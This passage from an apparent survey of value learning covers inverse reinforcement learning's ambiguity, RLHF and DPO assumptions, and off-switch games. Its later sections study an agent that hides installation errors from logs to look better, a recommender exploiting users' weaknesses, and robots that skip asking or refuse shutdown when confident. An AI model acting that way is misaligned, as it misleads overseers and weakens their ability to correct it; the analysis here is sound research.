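| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Leave the cake in the shop, serve cake at home |
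| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Buy the cake in the shop, take it away at home |
| Creature of reflex | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Dieter who gives in | 1 in the shop, −1 at home | 0 | Leave the cake in the shop, take it away at home |

Most people would choose the last reading, in which she wants to keep to her diet but can't resist cake within reach. All four readings predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer will not distinguish this one from the others.

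The alignment researcher Rohin Shah discussed a similar case in an interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan. Filan objected that someone can eat cake and still care about living a long time, and that a machine would also see that person put on a seat belt. Shah answered that a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational would then infer that they don't want violent accidents but don't mind dying of whatever cake causes. With enough such distinctions, the machine can explain any combination of habits as rational.

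### The cost of choosing wrongly

The regret of a policy under a reward function is how far its expected total reward falls short of the best possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that any policy an assistant follows has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

This follows from comparing a reward function with its negative. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the values of its best and worst policies, and call that gap G. Under R, the assistant's shortfall is the value of the best policy minus the value of the assistant's policy. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the shortfall is the value of the assistant's policy minus the value of the worst, both measured by R. The two shortfalls add up to G, so at least one is G/2 or more.

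Suppose that either serving the dieter cake is worth 1 and withholding it is worth −1, or the reverse, so the wrong choice has a regret of 2. An assistant that always serves cake has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret than that.

The bound covers only the worst case. Someone who is 99% sure the dieter wants the cake can serve it with an expected regret of 0.02. So the bound matters only if nothing justifies such confidence. People who hope to do without a theory of human error usually appeal to simplicity to justify it.

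### Whether simplicity can decide

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A program that contains the simplest pair compatible with the dieter's policy π can apply the planner to the reward function to get π, and a few more lines of code will turn π into any of the three strange pairs. So the shortest program for each strange pair is longer than the one for the simplest pair by at most a small constant, however complicated the dieter is. Similarly, adding two minus signs turns any sensible pair into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

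Penalising only complicated reward functions fails because the agent that acts purely on reflex has the simplest one possible, and penalising only complicated planners fails because the greedy planner is a very short program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length fails too.

These proofs establish less than the paper's title suggests. In the standard prior based on program length, every extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest, even a small constant difference in length could make it much more probable than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires the sensible pair to be well above the minimum length, which they present as a conjecture.

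Their main argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of information about bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for goods, and this anchoring bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of such effects in every situation, while the strange pairs would not. One reply is that human behaviour comes from a brain, and the shortest program for the behaviour might already compute something like the person's real goals and biases, so including that information would not make the program longer. Armstrong answers that there would then have to be a simple way to get the biases from the policy, and nobody has found one. That failure is some evidence for the conjecture, but people have also failed for long periods to find simple laws that did exist.

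Another possible solution is to choose a programming language in which the sensible pair has a short description. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in some languages the pair's whole description is a single "0". But designing such a language would require already knowing which pair is sensible, much as interpreting a waterfall's motion as chess moves requires knowing how to play chess.

### Assuming the wrong planner

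In practice, people who use IRL assume a planner and hope it is close enough. Steinhardt and Evans simulated what happens when it isn't. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and finishing early is slightly better. A rational person would either do it at once or never do it, but Alice leaves it until the last day. One algorithm assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because the algorithm could fit the whole sequence only by treating her behaviour as very noisy. A second algorithm, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate costs and so keeps putting the task off, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

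Checking predictions may not expose an error of this kind. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A theory that includes the goal could be less accurate if it gets a few details wrong, even though only it would predict what the person will do when a shortcut appears.

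Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage more systematically. They used simulated people, whose values are known, so that they could check the inferred values. If they had asked real people what they value, they would still have needed to know how those reports relate to the people's values. Each simulated person had one of eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. An algorithm that treated a biased person as rational apart from noise sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

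Chan and colleagues also found that an algorithm with the correct error model could often learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she likes going fast. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't stays in lane, so the mistake reveals the preference. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality improved inference at some strength. An error model therefore provides information about values as well as correcting for noise. An algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. How wrong an error model can be before inference fails is a separate question.

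### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so a natural approach is to try to learn the planner along with the reward function. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or easily tempted by a smaller reward along the way. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network served as the planner. They scored each inferred reward function by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it.

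Training the planner and the reward function together, with nothing to favour sensible planners, produced a score close to zero. A randomly chosen reward function would earn about the same, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The researchers then tried assuming that people are close to optimal, and trained the network to imitate perfect planners before letting it adjust to the biased ones. In a separate version, they assumed that the true reward function is known for some tasks. The network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.

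| How the algorithm obtained its planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned with the rewards, no assumption about rationality | 2.6% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

Learning the biases was better than assuming either standard model, but a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact, hand-written planner scored 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss dwarfs the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results support learning more than this conclusion suggests. On a noisy version of the same person, the exact planner scored only 8.7% while the learned planners stayed at around 90%, so an exact planner is valuable only when its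 assumptions about the person are roughly right.

Both methods also assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so the code used one neural network for all the grids. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks. The assumption that people are close to optimal is also plausible for walking across a room but much less plausible for running a city, which is the sort of task where Christiano wants AI systems to do better than people.

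The rewards that the method assumes are known must also come from somewhere. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one, whatever the prize means to the person. This avoids having to know how much people value money, but it still assumes that they treat probabilities correctly, which they are known to get wrong. Shah told Filan that he was not at all convinced the 2019 method would matter for aligning very capable AI, although he expected helpful systems to infer people's preferences from many kinds of evidence.

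### How people manage it

People usually work out each other's goals well enough to live together. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about someone's reward function or planner that no amount of observation could establish. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives as examples the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it, and that moral values matter more than tastes in food.

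This reply amounts to conceding that an adequate set of assumptions exists and that a human mind can hold it. But people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A machine that copied one person's way of reading others would also copy assumptions shaped by that person's culture and history.

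Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers how a machine might learn the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour using a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring labelled "bias". In his optimistic scenario, the machine generalises correctly from these examples to the categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then use psychology papers and novels as information about people. Without those categories, it would treat a psychology paper only as another example of human behaviour. Language models have since made it a practical question whether a machine can generalise this way.

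In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are less distinct. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and that the brain seems to reuse its disgust machinery for moral ideas about purity. A machine might then sort the labelled examples perfectly but misclassify everything else. Greater intelligence would not fix this, because the examples would not determine which categories people meant.

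### Looking inside, and asking

A person's reasoning could also be evidence of their values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a different Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one other hand can beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one better hand. She calls in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read her thinking as a computer program might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

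Looking inside an agent can show things about it that its actions don't, but only to someone who knows what the parts mean. A program might have a variable named after the probability of winning. A brain has no such labels, so finding the equivalent requires a theory of how brain activity relates to beliefs and wants. Even a full understanding of the mechanism may not settle what the agent values. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose whole algorithm is to keep pressing one button until an observer presses a switch, and then to keep pressing another. The switch may have overridden what the agent wanted, freed it from a constraint or changed what it likes, and the algorithm doesn't determine which.

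In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, Sammy Martin suggests also asking people what they approve of and comparing their answers with what they do. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the same preferences lie behind both, the differences must come from bias. The dieter who eats the cake and wishes she hadn't provides this kind of evidence. Martin accepts that a machine would still need to know something about what counts as a bias, but thinks it might need to know much less. This method has the same weakness as a panel of reviewers. If the dieter has a false belief about nutrition, it will affect both what she eats and what she approves of, so the comparison will not reveal it.

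Steinhardt and Evans mention a related proposal to treat the choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period as a reliable sign of their values. Predicting those choices is an ordinary prediction problem. The proposal makes the normative assumption that reflection brings people closer to what they value, but this assumption is far shorter than a catalogue of human biases.

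### How much has to be assumed

Some readers of Armstrong's work think the necessary assumptions are modest. One commenter said he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems reason enough to reject the idea that people always do what they least want. Armstrong agreed that the three strange pairs are easy to eliminate, since it is enough to state that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. But he thinks a vast number of other wrong pairs would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that anyone who kept adding assumptions until only the right pair was left would in effect have specified that pair by hand. The commenter replied that each example rules out a large share of the bad reward functions, not just one.

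The disagreement is about how much each assumption eliminates. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidate reward functions, a hundred assumptions will leave only one if each removes half of those that remain, but the task is hopeless if each removes a single candidate. Neither side has shown which case is closer to the truth for people. In Shah and colleagues' grids, assuming near-optimality alone raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%, which supports the commenter for simple tasks. An assistant also doesn't need to find the exact reward function, as long as the remaining candidates lead to similar actions. On the other side, Gorman and Armstrong judge that a complete handwritten list of normative assumptions would be prohibitively complex. They expect developers to try some out, see what the AI system does and refine them.

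Another suggestion is to give the system a broad prior over reward functions and let it update as it observes people. Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are not simply facts about the world, so the system also needs what he calls bridging assumptions about how someone's behaviour should change its view of their preferences. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but would want more after being forced to take it. A system that assumes people know and act on their own reward functions can fit both facts with a reward function that values heroin only for people who have been forced to take it. Under that reward function, forcing heroin on someone could be a good way to satisfy their preferences. Almost anyone would say that the drug had overridden what the person wanted, but this judgement is itself a bridging assumption, which the system will not find in the behaviour.

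Learning human biases successfully would create another danger, because a system that knows people's weaknesses can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends videos to users who have both preferences and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When a system knew both and aimed only to get its videos watched to the end, users finished them about 77% of the time and were worse off than if they had done something else. When a system with the same knowledge picked the videos users would prefer, they finished only about 46% of the time but were better off. The sizes of these effects depend on the formulas in the simulation. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn values directly than to learn biases first and deduce the values from behaviour. Shah and colleagues had learned biases first when they trained a planner on tasks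 with known rewards.

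## Learning from comparisons between outputs

People who can't say what makes a summary good can often still pick the better of two, and learning from comparisons relies on this ability. The method seems to avoid the problem that inverse reinforcement learning runs into, because the developer asks raters directly which output is better.

The developer still has to turn the choices into rewards, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the odds of a rater preferring A to B are exp(r_A − r_B). This formula is an error model, since it gives the probability that a rater will pick the worse output for any difference in quality. If the rewards differ by 1, the rater errs 27% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 5% of the time. It assumes that errors follow the same formula in every comparison, that raters can see everything that matters about the outputs, and that all the choices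 reflect a single set of preferences. A developer can check some of these assumptions against the choices.

### Testing the formula on three outputs

Suppose A beats B in 80% of comparisons and B beats C in 80%. The odds are 4 to 1 each time, and under the formula the odds multiply, so A should beat C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, no three rewards can reproduce the data, even though the order is clearly A, B, C.

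Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a general test. They add the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the sum is always zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. In the example it is 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.39. They call the average of the squared sum over randomly chosen triples the triangle-curl, and it is zero exactly when some reward function fits the preferences. A larger neural network can approximate a complicated reward function more closely, but it can't remove the error that comes from the curl.

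Failing this test may do little harm. In the example, the fitted rewards still put A first and C last, which is enough for someone who only wants the best output. Passing the test doesn't establish that the inferred rewards are right, because it can detect a bad noise law but not errors caused by what the reviewer can't see. The code reviewer who can't see a program's hidden flaw responds consistently to how good each program appears, so their choices can have a triangle-curl of zero while the inferred rewards are wrong.

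### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to RLHF, which they describe as complex and often unstable.

The derivation begins with the last stage of RLHF. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model produces response y, and π(y) the probability after training. RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest average, over its own responses, of

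r(y) − λ ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where r(y) is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. If π can be any probability distribution at all, the best choice is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this policy π*. The quantity that RLHF maximises then equals λ ln Z minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so nothing beats π*.

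Nobody can use this solution directly, because computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = λ ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + λ ln Z

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

r_A − r_B = λ ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − λ ln(π(B) / π₀(B))

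The developer puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For the reviewer who prefers program A 80% of the time, the difference has to be ln 4. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the model writing A rather than B by 4 if λ = 1, and by 4¹⁰, or about a million, if λ = 0.1. It does so whether or not A has a flaw that the reviewer missed.

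DPO removes the separately trained reward model and reinforcement learning, which makes training much simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). But it keeps the same likelihood for raters' choices. Rafailov and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model with the rewards written in a different form, and in their subtitle they call the language model "secretly a reward model". So DPO makes the same assumptions about raters as RLHF. DPO is still a way to save computation and engineering effort, but removing the reward model doesn't remove the need to interpret the raters.

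### Rewards that the language model cannot express

The derivation also assumes that π can be any probability distribution. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest match to the true rewards among the rewards the model can express. Which match is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

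They give an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model starts with equal probabilities and has a single parameter θ, with the three probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best one. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, raters prefer the first, and DPO increases θ until λθ is about 1, the true difference in reward. With λ = 2, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.88. If most of the comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have moved θ the other way and raised the average reward.

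The raters in this example follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and supply unlimited data, so better knowledge of human error would not help. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward. DPO in effect replaces the reward model with a new condition on what the language model can express and which pairs people compared. This condition is separate from M.

Gopalan and colleagues also propose AuxDPO, a remedy that gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the language model can't express, so that the rest pushes the model towards the policy RLHF would have found. They tested AuxDPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, using MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. After training on a separate, general set of preferences, the model's accuracy rose from 25% to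 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, because it aims to recover what RLHF would have done.

### Raters who disagree for unseen reasons

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward function to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, the day of the week, and passing lapses of judgement.

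In one example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers prefer essay tips and gain 1 from seeing them, while the other 20% need to know about the grant and lose 10 if they get essay tips instead. The tips do harm on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2), but they win 80% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores them 1.39 higher than the response about the grant.

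The formula treats how often people choose an output as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. This makes sense if noise explains the split, since people seldom misjudge large differences. But if disagreement explains it, the frequency measures only how many people prefer each output. Disagreement is therefore another possible explanation for the 80%, besides noise and a hidden flaw. The test on three outputs can't help here because there are only two.

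Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there are more than two outputs, the learned rewards rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any scores. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first although most raters prefer A to B. If C had not been included, A would have come first.

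Raters can also exploit this rule. If A's supporters pretend to like C better than B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters who want to influence the model a reason to misreport their preferences.

Asking for numerical ratings could fix the problem, but only if the ratings put everyone's gains and losses on a common scale. Ordinary regression would then recover the average utility even when there is hidden context. Finding such a scale is a modelling problem too.

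The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, needs no extra information from the raters. The reward model learns a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score, and a wide range is a sign that something unseen is affecting the raters' choices. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful a response was and others how harmless. The method detected the conflict from the choices alone. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

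For this use, nobody has to say in advance why raters disagree, which saves real work. But the method can't determine whose preferences should count for more, and it was the designers who chose to penalise uncertain responses. The method also depends on some disagreement among raters, so a flaw that they all miss won't widen the range of scores.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

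AI agents now do much of their work out of sight, and the people who judge them may see only a summary or a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study how this affects RLHF. In their model, the evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what the agent did, and compares outputs by their expected return (the total reward for everything that happened) under that belief. The evaluator otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF does not account for this belief, so it learns to maximise how good the agent's work appears.

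For any policy, the average apparent return equals the average true return, plus the evaluator's average overestimation, minus the evaluator's average underestimation. Suppose no policy both looks best and is best. Then the policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the evaluator must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and they extend the argument to DPO.

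Their main example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The agent gets 1 point for the driver and 10 for CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, or 6 if it also used a command that keeps the error message out of the log. The installation succeeds half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure. The evaluator therefore values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2.

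| After installing the driver, the agent | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries to install CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, because the evaluator rates a log with a visible failure lower than one that shows no errors, even when the missing errors look suspicious. RLHF would select the honest policy only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a log without errors concealed a failure.

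Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help either. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after the driver, for a return of 1, but the evaluator would estimate that return at −4.4. Attempting the installation without hiding errors has an expected return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so RLHF selects the attempt. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts a task that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

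### Knowing what the evaluator believes

The natural response is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the likelihood. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four cases, the two just described and two from a similar example. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none. A version given the exact beliefs the evaluator would form on seeing each log found it in three. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that the data would not be enough, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

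The case in the table still failed. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. A return function that puts an enormous value on success with errors suppressed, and a correspondingly low value on ordinary success, fits every choice. An agent trained on it would hide its errors. If anything, the hidden-model argument understates the problem here, because even a perfect account of the evaluator's beliefs does not determine what the evaluator values.

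Lang and colleagues prove that when the data do determine the return function, small errors in the beliefs attributed to evaluators lead only to small errors in the inferred returns. A developer could therefore work with an approximate account of those beliefs, provided it was close enough.

Even an approximate account is hard to write down in this form, since it has to give a probability for every possible history behind every possible log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it more realistic that people judge outputs by their features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security vulnerability. They assume that the value of an output is a weighted sum:

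true value = sum over features of (actual strength × weight)

feedback = sum over features of (strength the evaluator believes × weight)

The weights represent what the evaluator cares about and are the same in both lines. A human belief model consists of the list of features, their actual strengths in every possible output, the strengths the evaluator perceives in each output shown, and any restrictions on the weights. Given this model, only the weights remain to be inferred from the feedback.

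Suppose two valid programs contain the same vulnerability and are otherwise alike. The evaluator notices it in the first program and gives a score of 1, but misses it in the second and gives a score of 3. A developer who models the evaluator's beliefs can infer that the vulnerability's weight is 1 − 3 = −2, because the beliefs about the two programs differ only in the vulnerability. The developer can then correct the second score to 1.

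If the evaluator had never noticed a vulnerability in any program, the weight given to vulnerabilities would not have affected the feedback, so a reward function that rewards them would fit the feedback as well as one that penalises them. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of all changes to the true values that would not alter the feedback, and call a belief model complete when the only such change is zero.

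A belief model is complete if one can build the actual features of every possible output by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the evaluator perceived in the outputs shown. In practice, this means evaluators may miss a kind of flaw often, but not always. Prior knowledge about the weights can make up for missing observations. In another example, a developer who wants to write stories for a child needs the child's reactions to four stories to find the weights of four features, but only three if the developer already knows that the child likes scary stories exactly as much as she dislikes moral lessons.

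All of this assumes that the developer knows the belief model, and Lang and Forré show that this can require already knowing the true values of the outputs. For example, a model with a single feature, "goodness", always fits perfectly if the feature's actual strength is defined as the output's true value and its perceived strength as the evaluator's feedback. They therefore require a useful belief model to be easier to know than the values themselves, which is the fourth of the questions we ask about any method.

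### Covering

Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about or a record of how strongly evaluators perceive each one. Lang and Forré therefore propose a weaker requirement, which they call covering. One belief model covers another if, for every set of weights in the second, some set of weights in the first produces the same true values and the same feedback. They prove that if a model is complete and covers the evaluator's real belief model, then any weights in it that reproduce the feedback also give the true values. The developer therefore doesn't need to know what the real model is.

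A covering model can use features that look nothing like the evaluator's, as long as each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the model's features and the same weights work for both actual and perceived strengths. The developer doesn't have to know the weights.

Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the activations of a large pretrained model, because researchers have found many human concepts represented there in roughly linear form. The developer would need two versions of the model. One is given the full record of what the AI system did and supplies the actual features, while the other imitates the evaluator's understanding and supplies the perceived features. The developer finds weights that predict the evaluator's feedback from the perceived features, then applies the same weights to the actual features to score the AI system's work.

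In the simplest case, the evaluator's only handicap is missing information. The same network can then fill both roles, reading only what the evaluator saw while the developer fits the weights and the full record afterwards. This is a small change to standard RLHF, in which the reward model may read a full transcript during training even though the evaluator saw only a log. If the evaluator also misunderstands what they see, the imitation has to misunderstand it too. Lang and Forré propose achieving this by prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the plan, and they haven't tested it. A prompt may change what a network writes without changing how it represents the facts internally.

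The proposal doesn't require the developer to supply a catalogue of human values, an explicit theory of bias or a table of beliefs. It relies instead on two claims about the pretrained model. The first is that the model represents the concepts that matter to people, including facts that people can't check, such as whether a very long proof is correct. The second is that the model's imitation of the evaluator has the same blind spots as the evaluator. A developer could test the second claim by planting vulnerabilities in programs and checking whether the imitation misses the same ones that reviewers miss, but only for kinds of vulnerability that the developer knows how to plant.

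There is also a tradeoff between covering and completeness. A model with more features is more likely to cover the evaluator's beliefs, but a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. If the network has 10,000 independent features and the developer knows nothing in advance about their weights, evaluators must judge at least 10,000 suitably different outputs before the feedback can determine the weights. Collecting that many judgements is feasible, but if evaluators never perceive some kind of flaw, the real belief model is ambiguous about it unless prior knowledge supplies its weight, and any covering model is at least as ambiguous.

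## Making the AI uncertain about what people want

Reward uncertainty is meant to give an AI system reasons to ask questions, defer to people and let them switch it off. In theory, nobody has to get human values right in advance, because the system will learn them over time and accept correction in the meantime.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised the idea as a game, which researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over its values. Because they share the reward, both gain when the person teaches the robot about θ.

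In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items of stationery, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.53, someone working alone would make two paperclips. Suppose the robot starts with no leaning either way and assumes that people act as if they were alone. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot will conclude only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.53, or about 48.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person therefore teaches the robot best by making one of each, even though two paperclips would be worth slightly more on their own.

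The robot therefore still needs a likelihood, P(feedback | values), which is an assumption about how people choose their actions given θ. The approach adds a reason for the robot to keep learning and to let people intervene.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

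Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 75% chance of being worth 1 and a 25% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A person who always chooses correctly would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.75. In general, waiting for such a person is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never less than the robot could get by acting or by switching itself off, and it is more whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

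The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about U. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about U from a press and would have no reason to allow a shutdown it expected to be harmful.

People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.75 − e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 25%. Once the robot is 95% sure, acting is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.95 − e, so it goes ahead if e is above 5%. When the stakes are equal, as here, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

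They also derive a general condition. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and a correction is a choice that overrides the robot's best guess. The slope is large when people's choices respond strongly to value. The robot defers when this quantity is positive, and to calculate it the robot needs π, which is an error model.

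A designer might try to avoid depending on π by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Freedman and Gleave point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) that the original result also assumes that asking carries no penalty, the person is rational and the game lasts one round. A robot that is 95% sure gains at most 0.05 by asking, so it will not ask if doing so reduces its payoff by more than that.

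### When the AI knows things the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has written code to delete some files. The assistant sees whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type, but only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

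| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

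Giving people more information doesn't necessarily make the assistant ask more often. In a variant with three versions, letting the user see the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the average from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then stops asking about one type of code. But if the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, there is always a best strategy in which it defers every time.

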